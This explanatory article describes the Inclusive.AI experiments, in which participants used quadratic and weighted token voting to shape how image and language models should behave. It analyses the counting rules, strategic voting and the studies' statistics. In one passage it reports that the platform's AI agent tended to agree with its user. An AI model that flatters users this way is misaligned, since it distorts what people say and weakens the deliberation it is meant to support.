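# Quadratic and ranked voting in the Inclusive.AI experiments on AI behavior

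## What was Inclusive.AI, and how were its two voting experiments run?

Inclusive.AI is a web platform on which people discuss how an AI model should behave and then vote with tokens. Tanusree Sharma, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Illinois, built it with colleagues from Illinois, the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University. OpenAI funded the work through a 2023 grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI. The team ran two randomized experiments on the platform. In the image study, participants voted on what an image generator should do about gender stereotypes. In the video study, they voted on how a language model should interpret a clip from a political debate. The researchers varied how they distributed and counted the tokens in both experiments.

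### Why a majority vote might not be enough

A company that offers an AI model to the public has to settle many questions on which its users disagree. For example, when someone asks an image generator for a picture of a nurse without specifying the nurse's gender, the model could show the most common case, vary the picture, or guess what this particular user wants. Companies mostly decide such questions alone. According to *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI and its competitors write internal policies on what a model may say or depict and then build those policies into its training. The groups that the policies affect have no formal say.

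The obvious democratic alternative is to let users vote and do what the majority wants. With four options on the ballot, it may be that none gets more than half the votes, and then the one with the most votes usually wins. Such a vote counts how many people are on each side but ignores how much each of them has at stake. If 90 out of 100 users mildly prefer a new setting and the other ten cannot do their jobs with it, the setting still wins.

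This count leaves out intensity of preference, the usual term for how much an outcome matters to a voter. The ten losers are a strongly affected minority, a group smaller than half the electorate to whom the decision matters much more than to everyone else.

*Inclusive.AI*, the first report on the image study by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, gives a real example of this from Be My Eyes, an app through which sighted volunteers describe things to blind people. The app introduced an automatic describer, run on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, that would not describe people in pictures. Nobody had consulted the blind users, who protested. Most users of AI products would presumably never have noticed the rule, so a simple vote among all of them would have been a poor measure of the harm it did.

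Sharma and her colleagues favor quadratic voting, in which casting v votes for an option uses v squared tokens, so 2 votes use 4 tokens. They argue that it lets minorities influence decisions that deeply affect them. How far their experiments can test that claim depends on who voted, what they voted on, and who opposed them.

### Tokens without a market

The team took its voting mechanisms from decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that makes decisions by token votes recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member can secretly rewrite. Programs called smart contracts track how many tokens each member holds and enforce the group's rules. Usually one token counts as one vote, so members who buy more tokens get more votes.

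The researchers knew DAOs well. On the project's web page, University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, they mention an earlier analysis of more than 100 DAOs. In OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), the recording of a demonstration day for the grantees, a member said that one token, one vote worried the team because underserved groups tend to have fewer resources and so collect fewer tokens, which lets richer voters outvote them.

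That worry does not apply directly to the experiments, because nobody had to buy tokens on Inclusive.AI. The researchers issued them and set each participant's token budget (the number of voting tokens one person may spend). The blockchain tools gave each vote a signature that outsiders can check, but counting the votes in an ordinary database would have produced the same winners.

### From sign-up to survey

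Participants signed up with an email address. Behind the scenes, a third-party service created a digital wallet for each participant, and a smart contract credited it with voting tokens. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in the video study then received a two-minute introduction to the task and the app.

Participants then had a conversation with an AI agent. In the image study, it started from a picture that DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO." The picture showed a woman as the nurse and a man as the CEO. The agent asked whether the participant would want this presented differently (yes, no or maybe), then asked for clarification so that a vague unease about the picture might become a stated preference. In the video study, the participant watched the debate clip, read GPT-4's interpretation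 of it and answered a similar opening question about whether the interpretation was useful.

Participants then joined a group discussion. The app suggested topics, a feature the team added to the video study after pilot participants had trouble starting a conversation. In the image study, Sharma and colleagues found that participants made disconnected points to the agent but gave more considered answers to one another, often disagreeing openly. The researchers suspect this was partly because the agent tended to agree with its user.

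Participants voted through Snapshot, a service that lets DAOs hold votes without paying to write every ballot to the blockchain. The team set up a separate Snapshot "space," with its own voting rules, for each experimental group. Each participant divided tokens among four options and clicked "Cast Vote," and their wallet signed the ballot. The vote in the video study stayed open for 48 hours.

Participants finished with a survey. They rated statements about the voting rule and the distribution of tokens on a five-point scale. They also answered the V-Dem questions, which the team adapted from the Varieties of Democracy project, used by political scientists to measure how democratic a country is. One of these items in the video study measured agreement that the voting process was "free and fair." Participants in the image study received a $40 gift card for about an hour, and those in the video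 study received $30.

### Who wrote the ballot

Participants voted on a proposal that the researchers had put up in the role of an AI company. For the image study the proposal bore the title "Update Current AI Model" and offered four options:

1. Use the current model as it is.
2. Draw on more information about the user.
3. Keep track of what each user prefers and apply it.
4. Attach particular flags or tags to requests.

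Sharma and colleagues drew these ballot options from what people had said in the chats and group discussions, but the researchers chose which remarks to include and how to word them. The suggested discussion topics came from an earlier pilot with 56 people from the United States and the Global South.

The second and third options concern what the system knows about its user, and the fourth concerns what goes into a request. No option specifies what the model should draw when it knows nothing about the user, for example equal numbers of men and women. This makes it hard to tell which option a person who feels harmed by the stereotype should have picked, and even harder to identify one as the choice of a strongly affected minority. A participant might also have liked personalized pictures but disliked the tracking that the third option involves. Some did raise privacy worries in the discussions.

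The ballot of the video study changed more visibly on its way to the voters. The team began with options from the research literature: keep the current model, "context-aware adaptation," a feedback loop, and an "advanced modality integration technique." After 20 pilot sessions, Sharma and colleagues replaced the two technical items with things that an ordinary viewer might ask for. The final list read:

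1. Keep the current model.
2. Provide more specific facts.
3. Integrate a user feedback loop.
4. Analyze the speakers' emotions and sentiment.

These options are easier to vote on, but they conflict less with one another. A company could provide more facts, collect feedback and analyze emotions together, so voters who put a token on one option are mostly saying it should take priority.

### Four versions of the same vote

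Both studies tested every combination of two counting rules and two ways of distributing tokens, which made four groups. The system assigned each participant to a group at random, and participants did not know which group they were in. Because random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike on average, the researchers can attribute a difference between them to the voting arrangement.

The experiments used two counting rules, quadratic voting and a rule that the researchers call "ranked" voting in most of their tables. The name "ranked" has caused confusion. In ranked-choice voting, voters only put the options in order, but participants in the "ranked" groups split their tokens among the options as they liked, and each token counted as one vote. The accurate name is weighted voting, which the team also uses in places. At the demonstration day that OpenAI recorded, a team member said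 that weighted choice served as a "proxy" for ranked choice. It is a loose proxy, because a voter who splits 100 tokens 90 to 10 shows a strength of preference that an ordering can't express. Both rules let people show this strength, but they differ in how many votes a person gets by concentrating tokens on a favorite.

Half of the groups used an equal distribution, with the same token budget for everyone. The other half used a 20/80 distribution, in which one fifth of the participants received four fifths of all tokens. Each participant in that fifth had four times the average budget, while everyone else had a quarter of the average, a 16-fold difference.

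The team had two different reasons for testing unequal voting power. In the 2026 article, Sharma and colleagues suggest that it could help a minority when an AI feature matters most to an underserved group, such as a tool for people with impaired vision. In the video study, the same split represents early adopters' outsized influence. The researchers call the favored voters "early adopters" in both studies, and neither study describes giving the large budgets to people with more at stake. The experiments gave voters unequal power, but the design does not test whether it went to the people who needed it.

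The groups were small:

| Group | Image study, Global South | Image study, blind users in the US | Video study, US residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting, equal distribution | 26 | 20 | 29 |
| Quadratic voting, 20/80 distribution | 24 | 19 | 30 |
| Weighted voting, equal distribution | 27 | 18 | 27 |
| Weighted voting, 20/80 distribution | 25 | 18 | 28 |
| Total | 102 | 75 | 114 |

If the researchers applied the 20/80 split within each of these groups, about four of the 18 blind users in the image study's last group held most of that group's tokens. Their preferences could easily change the result under any voting rule.

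Another difficulty with the image study is that each experimental group held its own forum discussion. One persuasive person could shift a whole group, and the shift would then look like an effect of the voting rule. Running several separate forums under each arrangement would have dealt with this, but it would have required many more participants.

At the demonstration day, team members explained that they had left out many voting rules because further variants would have pushed the number of groups to 16, which they could not manage in the time they had. Sharma and colleagues write in both the 2026 article and their article on the video study that quadratic voting gave marginalized voices significantly more impact than a traditional one-person-one-vote system would have. But no group in either study cast ordinary single votes, so neither experiment tested that comparison.

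### The image study: two electorates that never met

The image study had two rounds, the first with 102 participants from countries of the Global South, including Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second with 75 blind users living in the United States. The team looked for adults from these two underserved populations who already used generative AI, and found them through personal contacts, a Facebook page and direct messages. Sharma and colleagues also mention answering questions through participants' accounts on Prolific, a marketplace for research volunteers, so recruitment may have been broader. This is a convenience sample, so its votes can't be taken as the opinion of blind Americans or of the Global South. The team reports that about three quarters of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and just over half used tools such as ChatGPT almost every day.

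Nothing in the 2026 article suggests that the two populations ever voted together. Sharma and colleagues pool the satisfaction survey answers across all 177 people, but they report and analyze the votes round by round and describe no joint ballot.

Who voted matters more than any other feature of the design for the question of minority protection. Blind people are a minority among users of AI, but every voter in the second round was blind, so there was no sighted majority to outvote them. The same is true of the participants from the Global South in the first round. The team recruited people from groups that large technology companies often overlook, which is worthwhile in itself, and learned how members of those groups vote among themselves under different rules. It did not have them vote against a majority, which is the situation in which quadratic voting is supposed to protect them. It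 also did not select people by how large a stake they had in the particular question. A blind person may have strong feelings about image descriptions and no special interest in the sex of a nurse in a generated picture.

### The video study: a debate clip and a general public

The second experiment was about politics and involved a broader group of participants. The team first interviewed ten US journalists and media professionals to help choose a suitable video and to learn how experts would interpret one. The team chose a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. The journalists found ChatGPT's summary factually accurate but rather lifeless, because it had missed the interruptions, personal attacks and general hostility. The fourth option on the later ballot echoed that complaint.

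The team recruited the 114 voters, all US residents, through CloudResearch, an online participant service. Sharma and colleagues report four groups of 26 to 30 people in their text, but 27 to 30 in their table of votes. About half of the participants identified with the Democratic Party, a quarter were independent or unaffiliated, and 22 percent were Republicans. The Republicans were thus a minority within a shared electorate, and the image study had no such minority. But the researchers did not design the experiment to make them a strongly affected minority, and there is no obvious reason why a summary of an old debate should matter more to Republicans than to anyone else. The article appeared in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, after an earlier version circulated in 2024.

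### 183, 235 or 177 participants

The image study has three different reported sample sizes. In their undated first report, which the project page lists as an interim report to OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants, 102 in the first round and 81 in the second. The University of Illinois project page describes experiments with 235 users, and the 2026 article gives a sample of 177.

The first round has 102 people and identical voting figures in both the report and the article, so the drop from 183 to 177 comes from the second round, where the number of blind users fell from 81 to 75. The article does not explain what happened to the other six. The figure of 235 is harder to account for, because adding the 56 pilot participants to 183 gives 239, and adding them to 177 gives 233.

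The number of participants is 183 in the first report and 177 in the 2026 article, but the percentages for age, gender, education and ethnicity are the same to the second decimal. They fit neither total. For instance, the share of participants aged 18 to 24 is 32.07 percent in both versions, which matches 59 people out of 184 but no whole number of people out of 177 or 183. The average satisfaction scores are also identical despite the different totals. The team probably carried these passages over without recalculating them. The estimated effect of quadratic voting on perceived political equality is 0.2582 in both versions, but its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the voting rule made none) changed from 0.068 to 0.058, when perhaps it should not have.

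The 2026 article by Sharma and colleagues is inconsistent about where the participants lived. Its introduction refers to "177 US internet users," but a later passage says half of the participants were from the Global South, and the article's table of votes puts the number at 102 out of 177, or 58 percent. Penn State, where Sharma now works, gives a better description in its announcement, *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, which says the participants were "from around the world."

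These minor errors don't invalidate the experiment. The group sizes in the table of votes add up, so those are the numbers to use for the votes. Small differences in the survey answers are less reliable, because it is unclear exactly whose answers were included in the averages.

### Whether OpenAI used the results

OpenAI funded the project, and Penn State also lists the company as a collaborator, though the nine authors all give university addresses in the 2026 article. One hope behind the grant program was that an AI laboratory would adopt the teams' processes. At the demonstration day, the program's adviser Aviv Ovadya said he had asked every team to document its process on a standard card so that a company could see where it might use the process in its own decisions.

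Neither the team's publications nor Penn State's announcement reports that OpenAI changed DALL·E, ChatGPT or any other model because of a vote on Inclusive.AI. In their 2026 article, Sharma and colleagues still describe deployment as something for the future. They imagine a "Challenge this Response" button that would open a discussion and a vote whenever a user objects to a model's output.

Participants in the image study were more hopeful. When asked whether the designers of the final model would use their contributions appropriately, they gave an average agreement of 6.14 on a seven-point scale. One blind participant was skeptical and expected commercial pressure and lack of time to interfere. The others' optimism helps the experiment somewhat, because people who believe their votes count have a reason to spend their tokens carefully.

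## How did each voting rule turn tokens into a result?

Weighted voting adds up the tokens on each option. Quadratic voting takes the square root of the number of tokens each voter placed on an option, then adds the roots. Under both rules, the option with the highest total wins.

### Adding tokens or adding square roots

Suppose n people vote, and t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ stand for the tokens that each of them places on one particular option. That option's score is:

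- under weighted voting, t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ
- under quadratic voting, √t₁ + √t₂ + … + √tₙ

The system has to take the square root of each voter's tokens for an option before adding the results. If it took the root of the total instead, the option with the most tokens would still win.

Suppose a participant with 100 tokens places 64 on one option and 36 on another. Under weighted voting, the options get 64 and 36 votes. Under quadratic voting, they get 8 and 6. If the participant instead put all 100 tokens on the first option, it would get 100 votes under weighted voting and 10 under quadratic voting. So under quadratic voting, when the participant moves 36 tokens from the first option to the second, the first loses only 2 votes and the second gains 6.

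Under quadratic voting, each further vote for the same option takes more tokens than the one before. The first vote takes 1 token, the second takes 3 more, the third 5 more, and the tenth 19 more. The total for one option is therefore 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 tokens, which is why people describe the rule either as squaring the votes to get the tokens or as taking the square root of the tokens to get the votes. A voter who puts 25 tokens on each of four options casts 20 votes in total, while a voter who puts all 100 on one option casts 10. Under weighted voting, both cast 100.

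*Why does Quadratic Voting take square roots?*, a page of notes on the rule, connects the square-root description with a change in what voters spend. In the original version, voters bought votes with real money, which made the rule hard to use in practice. The later version gives voters a fixed amount of virtual currency that they can't transfer and that expires at the voting deadline. Inclusive.AI's tokens were this kind of currency.

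The option-by-option rule takes the square root of the tokens a voter puts on each option. A cruder rule, easily confused with it, takes the square root of all the tokens a voter holds and lets the voter divide the resulting votes. If a voter splits 100 tokens 64–36, the first rule gives 8 and 6 votes, while the second gives 6.4 and 3.6, which add up to the same 10 votes as any other split. Spreading tokens across options therefore raises a voter's total only under the option-by-option rule. In the image study, Sharma and colleagues define the number of votes as the square root of the tokens "used," which fits that rule.

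### What a ranking would have recorded

Judging by the articles' descriptions, the "ranked" condition was almost certainly weighted voting. In the image study, Sharma and colleagues variously call the method "ranked voting," "weighted ranking" and "preferential voting with weighted aggregation." But their explanation of what participants could do matches, almost word for word, the weighted voting entry in *Voting types*, the user guide for Snapshot, the service that ran the votes. The guide has a separate entry for ranked-choice voting, so Snapshot also offered a true ranking method.

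The published figures also suggest that participants in the "ranked" groups did more than put the options in order. Both studies report what fraction of their tokens these participants placed on each option, which can't be calculated from rankings alone.

A true ranking records only the order of the options, so voters whose preferences differ greatly in strength can submit the same ballot. If one voter would split 100 tokens 40, 30, 20 and 10, and another would split them 97, 2, 1 and 0 across the options in the same order, their rankings would be identical, even though the second voter cares almost only about the favorite. Snapshot also requires voters to rank every option, which can force them to invent preferences. Someone who finds three of the four options equally bad still has to put one of them second. With tokens, that person could leave all three at zero.

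Ranked-choice and weighted voting also count votes differently. Snapshot's ranked-choice voting uses instant runoff, which starts by counting only first choices. If no option has more than half of them, the one with the fewest is eliminated and its supporters' ballots move to their next choice. This repeats until an option has more than half. Weighted voting has no rounds or transfers. Results from the "ranked" groups therefore can't be used as evidence for or against ranked-choice voting.

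### Seven voters, four options

The counting rule can change the winner even when every ballot stays the same. For example, seven voters might each have 100 tokens. Two care only about option A and put all their tokens on it. The other five like B best but like C and D nearly as much, so they each put 36 tokens on B, 32 on C and 32 on D.

| Option | Support | Weighted voting | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
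| A | 2 voters with 100 tokens each | 200 | 20 |
| B | 5 voters with 36 tokens each | 180 | 30 |
| C | 5 voters with 32 tokens each | 160 | 28.3 |
| D | 5 voters with 32 tokens each | 160 | 28.3 |

Weighted voting elects A. Quadratic voting elects B, and A drops from first place to last.

When n supporters split X tokens equally among themselves and place them all on one option, its quadratic score is √(n × X). For A that is √(2 × 200), or 20, and for B it is √(5 × 180), or 30. The number of supporters matters as much as the number of tokens, whereas weighted voting counts only the tokens. On a single question, quadratic counting therefore favors broad support over concentrated support.

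This example fits poorly with the claim that quadratic voting protects minorities. The two A voters express the strongest preference the ballot allows. If they are a strongly affected minority, they would win under weighted voting but lose under quadratic voting, which elects B, the majority's choice. B would also win by five to two if each person had one vote, and in the first round of ranked-choice voting.

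Sharma and colleagues chose quadratic voting for the image study partly to help minorities and partly because DAO practitioners see it as a way to emphasize how many people vote over how much voting power they hold. If a minority is a small number of people, these aims conflict on a single question, because emphasizing the number of voters puts the smaller group at a disadvantage.

Quadratic voting protects minorities much better if "minority" means people with few tokens. In Snapshot's example of the rule, Alice puts 9 tokens on option A, while Bob puts 4 on option B and Maria and John put 1 each on B. A would win a weighted vote by 9 to 6. Under quadratic voting, A gets 3 votes and B gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so B wins. This protects the poorer voters from a rich one, which is useful in a DAO where a few members own most of the tokens. But the poorer voters in this example are a majority, three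 of the four people voting.

### Why Snapshot squares the total

Snapshot does one more thing before it reports a quadratic result. After adding the roots for each option, it squares the sum. In Alice's vote, 3 becomes 9 and 4 becomes 16. The squares add up to 25, so Snapshot reports 36 percent for A and 64 percent for B. It then applies these percentages to the 15 tokens that the four voters hold, which gives A 5.4 and B 9.6. (The guide miscounts the voters as three and the tokens as 14 at one point, but the percentages are right.)

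Squaring can change the reported margin but not the winner, because scores are never negative and the larger of two such numbers always has the larger square. Without squaring, A would have 3 of 7 votes, or 43 percent, and B would have 57 percent. Squaring increases B's lead from 14 percentage points to 28. In the seven-voter election, it raises B's share from 28.2 to 31.0 percent and lowers A's from 18.8 to 13.8 percent.

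Snapshot says its method draws on quadratic funding, which divides a subsidy among projects according to how many people contribute and how much they give. Squaring makes some sense there because it turns votes back into tokens. An option with one backer gets exactly the tokens that person placed on it, as Alice's option does with its 9, and each additional backer adds a bonus for broader support. Squaring is unnecessary for choosing a single winner.

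The difference between Snapshot's percentages and the plain vote count could matter if a decision depended on the percentages. Sharma and colleagues mention in the video study that a Snapshot space can set a threshold that an option must reach before it counts toward changing the model. The article gives no figure for any threshold, but if it were 60 percent, option B in Alice's vote would pass on Snapshot's figures and fail on the plain vote count. The same problem would arise if a company used the percentages to decide how much effort to put into each option.

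The quadratic groups probably used this built-in tally. Snapshot lets a space's administrators fix the voting type in its settings, which would explain why the team gave each group its own space. But Sharma and colleagues never name the Snapshot voting type they selected, and they could have exported the ballots and counted them separately.

The uncertainty doesn't affect the team's published tables, because they show each group's average token shares, calculated before any roots or squares. A ballot of 64 and 36 tokens enters the average as 0.64 and 0.36 under either rule. The option with the highest average share in a quadratic group therefore may not have won the vote.

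### How a self-interested voter would spend the budget

So far the ballots have stayed the same while the rule changed. Real voters can adapt to the rule, and the best way to spend a token budget is quite different under the two rules.

Consider a voter who cares only about the outcome. Assume that every vote is equally likely to be decisive: one more vote raises an option's chance of winning by the same small amount, p, whichever option it is and however many votes the voter has already given it. Let u be the value to the voter of that option winning, compared with the result it would replace. Assume also that the voter spends the whole budget. As *Why does Quadratic Voting take square roots?* points out, there is no reason to save a currency that has no other use. (Some participants seem to have done so anyway, since the average shares in most groups of both studies add up to less than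 100 percent.)

Under weighted voting, t tokens on an option bring an expected gain of p × u × t, so each token adds p × u no matter how many the option already has. A token on the favorite therefore always adds more than a token on any other option, and the voter should put every token on the favorite.

Under quadratic voting, v votes for an option bring an expected gain of p × u × v and cost v² tokens. The calculation then goes as follows:

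1. When an option already has v votes from this voter, a small further fraction of a vote costs tokens at a rate of about 2v per vote. (This is the derivative of v².)
2. The last token spent on the option therefore brings a gain of about p × u ÷ 2v.
3. If that figure is higher for one option than for another, the voter gains by moving tokens toward it. That raises v there and brings the figure down.
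4. The voter has nothing left to gain from moving tokens once u ÷ v is the same for every option. At that point, the votes are in proportion to the values.
5. Tokens are votes squared, so the tokens are in proportion to the squares of the values.

For a voter with T tokens, the best number to place on an option of value u is T × u² divided by the sum of the squared values of all the options. Options the voter opposes get no tokens, because neither rule, as described here, allows votes against an option.

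For example, suppose a voter values one option at 4, another at 3, and the remaining two at 0. The squares of these values are 16 and 9, which total 25, so the voter should spend 64 of 100 tokens on the favorite and 36 on the runner-up. This is the ballot from the start of this section, and its 8 and 6 votes are proportional to the values of 4 and 3. The expected gain is (4 × 8 + 3 × 6) × p, or 50p, compared with 40p for putting everything on the favorite. An even split would bring about 49.5p, so a voter who gets the proportions slightly wrong loses little. Under weighted voting, the same 64–36 ballot would bring 364p, compared with 400p for putting everything on the favorite.

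In theory, the main attraction of quadratic voting is that it gives selfish voters a reason to reveal how much they value their second and third choices relative to their first. Weighted voting gives them a reason to hide this, so weighted ballots show strength of preference only if people fill them in sincerely.

The derivation also implies that, under weighted voting, five self-interested voters in the seven-voter election would put all their tokens on B, which would then beat A by 500 to 200. A wins only because the majority spreads its tokens to express its opinions and so gives up some of its power. People may well behave like that in a research study. One participant in the video study, quoted by Sharma and colleagues, said, "I split my votes across multiple issues, but I think this is the purpose." The theory predicts that the quadratic groups should have spread their tokens more,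 but how far participants adjusted to their rule is an empirical question.

The assumption that every vote is equally likely to be decisive is a strong one, especially with four options. If A and B are close and everyone expects C to lose, a vote for C is probably wasted, as a vote for a minor party often is. If p differs between options, the best number of quadratic votes for each is proportional to p × u, so a voter should spend almost nothing on a hopeless option, however much they like it. Under weighted voting, a voter should put all their tokens on the option with the highest p × u, which may be their second choice. Inclusive.AI's participants had talked in a forum before they voted, so some could probably guess which options were popular.

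Even under the original assumption, a quadratic ballot on one question shows only how much a voter values each option relative to the others. If a voter's stake in every option doubles, each squared value and their sum quadruple, so the best ballot stays the same. A blind user who can't work without option A and a sighted user who slightly prefers A and is indifferent among the rest should both put all 100 tokens on A, casting 10 votes each. They would need something else to spend tokens on, such as a second question, to show that the decision matters more to one of them.

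## Did the voting rule change what people chose for AI behavior?

The voting rule made little difference to which option participants liked best. In the video study, all four groups put the most tokens on providing more specific facts. In the first round of the image study, all four put the most on tracking what each user prefers. The rule's clearest effect was on using additional information about the user, an option that led in no group. In that same first round, the share of tokens put on this option was about 11 percentage points lower among quadratic voters than among ranked voters.

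These results describe how people filled in their ballots, not which option won after the count. The published averages are enough to identify the winner in only four of the 12 votes.

### Where the tokens went

Sharma and colleagues report the ballots as token shares, which are fractions of each participant's own budget. These are the average shares in the image study, in percent:

| Group | Keep current model | Use additional user information | Track user preferences | Add flags or tags | No option |
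|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, quadratic, equal | 16.3 | 16.0 | 32.2 | 25.8 | 9.8 |
| Round 1, quadratic, 20/80 | 9.0 | 14.9 | 33.6 | 26.5 | 16.0 |
| Round 1, weighted, equal | 14.8 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 21.0 | 6.7 |
| Round 1, weighted, 20/80 | 11.3 | 28.0 | 30.1 | 23.4 | 7.2 |
| Round 2, quadratic, equal | 12.1 | 21.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 5.5 |
| Round 2, quadratic, 20/80 | 10.8 | 21.0 | 32.1 | 34.4 | 1.7 |
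| Round 2, weighted, equal | 5.3 | 17.7 | 36.3 | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| Round 2, weighted, 20/80 | 10.7 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

The last column is what remains after adding up the four options. Either some participants left tokens unspent, or the researchers counted non-voters as zeros.

In the first round, with participants from the Global South, flags or tags came second in both quadratic groups, while additional user information came second in both weighted groups. In the second round, with blind participants, flags or tags led in three groups, and tracking preferences led in the fourth, which combined weighted voting with the 20/80 distribution. But the two options were nearly tied overall. Averaged over all 75 blind participants, tracking received 33.5 percent and flags 32.7 percent.

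The averages in the video study were:

| Group | Keep current model | Provide more specific facts | Integrate a feedback loop | Analyze emotions and sentiment | No option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 8.1 | 43.0 | 15.2 | 26.0 | 7.7 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 11.9 | 32.7 | 21.9 | 30.8 | 2.7 |
| Weighted, equal | 11.9 | 39.4 | 19.0 | 29.3 | 0.4 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 14.0 | 40.4 | 18.8 | 24.2 | 2.7 |

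The option for more specific facts came first in every group, but its lead over emotion analysis ranged from 2 to 17 points. Keeping the current model came last in 11 of the 12 groups, and its share was never much above 16 percent.

### The one clear effect

To test whether the voting arrangement made a difference in the image study, the researchers used MANOVA (multivariate analysis of variance), which checks whether groups differ on several measures at once, here the four token shares. By convention, a difference is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The tests gave these p-values:

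| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rule | 0.022 | 0.37 |
| Token distribution | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Voting rule, with interaction included | 0.107 | 0.39 |
| Token distribution, with interaction included | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Interaction of rule and distribution | 0.93 | 0.22 |

The voting rule had a significant effect in the first round. In separate estimates for each option, quadratic voting lowered the share for additional user information by 11.2 points, raised the shares for flags or tags by 4.0 points and for tracking by 1.8, and left the share for the current model almost unchanged. The increases add up to only about half of the decrease because the quadratic groups also placed fewer tokens overall.

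People placed fewer tokens under quadratic voting, but that alone does not explain why the additional information option lost support. It received about 18 percent of the tokens placed under quadratic voting and 29 percent of those placed under weighted voting, again a difference of 11 points.

A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations (which measure how widely individual shares varied) puts the true effect on this option between 5 and 18 points, but it ignores any influence participants had on one another in their group's forum. A single unusual forum can't explain the result, since both quadratic groups gave the option less than both weighted groups did. Still, if the forums alone had caused the differences, there would be a one-in-three chance of both groups under one voting rule giving the option more than both groups under the other.

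It is also unclear why quadratic voting would have this effect. In theory, it gives people a reason to spread their tokens more widely, which should help a second choice. Additional user information came second in the weighted groups, so one might have expected it to do better under quadratic voting. Sharma and colleagues report that participants tended to avoid the option but don't explain why.

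The second round does not support the effect. Blind participants who voted quadratically gave only 1.8 points less to additional user information than those who used weighted voting. With so few people, the same rough calculation gives a range from 10 points less to 6 points more, so a moderate effect remains possible.

### What happened when the team added an interaction

The researchers also ran the tests with an interaction term, which lets the effect of the voting rule depend on how they had distributed the tokens. In this version, the first-round p-value for the voting rule rose from 0.022 to 0.107, so the effect was no longer significant. In their first report, Sharma and colleagues suspect that it might be significant with a larger sample.

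The effect of the voting rule probably hasn't disappeared, because adding an interaction changes what the other tests measure. The team coded the equal distribution as 1 and the 20/80 distribution as 0. If the software used those codes unchanged, the new test of the voting rule compares only the two 20/80 groups, which have 49 people in total. A smaller sample makes the same difference harder to detect. The interaction has a p-value of 0.93, so there is no sign that the rule's effect depended on the token distribution. The simpler test is therefore the better guide, since it uses all 102 people.

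In the 2026 article, Sharma and colleagues write that the token distribution in the second round "significantly affects the voting outcome" among blind participants, but the p-value is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Under the same coding, this test compares the two weighted groups, which had 36 people in total. Flags or tags received 41 percent in the group with equal budgets and 22 percent in the 20/80 group. This large gap may be real, but it is also the most striking of many differences in the table.

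The researchers also conclude from a graph that the token distribution mattered under weighted voting but not under quadratic voting. However, the interaction between voting rule and token distribution had a p-value of 0.22, so the data are too weak to show that the two rules differed in this way.

There is little reason to expect unequal budgets to change token shares, because a participant with 400 tokens and one with 25 can split them in the same proportions. A larger budget matters mainly in the vote count, where it gives a participant more votes. Average shares weight every participant equally, so a test on token shares misses this most obvious effect of the 20/80 distribution.

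### The video study's claim about outcomes

Sharma and colleagues write in the abstract of the video study that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes," but they report no test of whether token shares or winners differed between the two rules. Their significant results for quadratic voting come from survey questions, such as whether participants thought the distribution of voting power might lead to unexpected outcomes. These are opinions about the process, which can differ even between groups that vote the same way.

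The average shares also show no sign that the voting rule affected the ballots. With the two groups under each rule combined, the option for more specific facts received 37.7 percent under quadratic voting and 39.9 percent under weighted voting. The largest difference for any option was 2.9 points, for keeping the current model. Differences of that size are normal between random groups this small. Elsewhere in the article, the researchers interpret the consistent support for facts and emotion analysis under both rules as a sign of "stable user preference," which fits the figures much better than the abstract does.

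The Inclusive.AI paper says that when budgets were unequal, early adopters in the 20/80 groups used their power to narrow the gap between emotion analysis and the feedback loop. The gap was smaller in those groups, by about 2 points under quadratic voting and 5 under weighted voting, but chance could easily produce either difference. The early adopters' extra tokens cannot be the cause, because the gaps are calculated from averages that count each participant equally.

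### Democrats and Republicans

Sharma and colleagues also compared the ballots by party, adjusting for the voting rule. Republicans gave less support than Democrats to more specific facts (p = 0.084) and more support to the feedback loop (p = 0.054). Both results narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the article does not report the size of either difference. The sample had only about 25 Republicans and 58 Democrats, so the comparison could have missed even a fairly large difference.

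The team is less cautious in its discussion, where it writes that Republicans "favored" the feedback loop. The word may suggest that the loop was their first choice, but the comparison shows only that they gave it more support than Democrats did.

Even if the difference is real, the article can't show whether the feedback loop did better under quadratic voting because of its Republican supporters, since it doesn't break down the ballots by both party and voting rule.

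### From ballots to winners

Sharma and colleagues write in the abstract of their first report on the image study that different voting arrangements "led to different winning outcomes." They chart the results for the four arrangements but don't name any winners or give vote totals in the text. Readers can work out some winners from the average shares, at least if each group's votes were counted separately.

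The winner is easiest to identify under weighted voting with equal budgets. An option's total is its average share multiplied by the number of participants and the budget, so the option with the highest average must have won. Tracking preferences had the highest average in the first round of the image study, the option of flags or tags had it in the second, and more specific facts had it in the video study.

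Quadratic voting with equal budgets is harder, because the same number of tokens brings more votes when more people placed them, and the average share doesn't show how many did. In the video study, however, the published figures are just enough to identify the winner:

1. Score each option by the average square root of its token shares. With equal budgets, this puts the options in the same order as the vote count.
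2. An average of square roots can't be higher than the square root of the average. Emotion analysis had an average share of 0.2597, so its score was at most √0.2597, or 0.510.
3. For an option with average share a and standard deviation s, the score is at least a^1.5 ÷ √(a² + s²). (This follows from Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages.) More specific facts had an average of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.3421, so its score was at least 0.513.

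The option for more specific facts therefore won, since the other two options had even lower maximum scores than emotion analysis. In the image study's quadratic groups with equal budgets, the possible scores of the top options overlap. The options with the highest average shares probably won there too, but confirming this would require the individual ballots.

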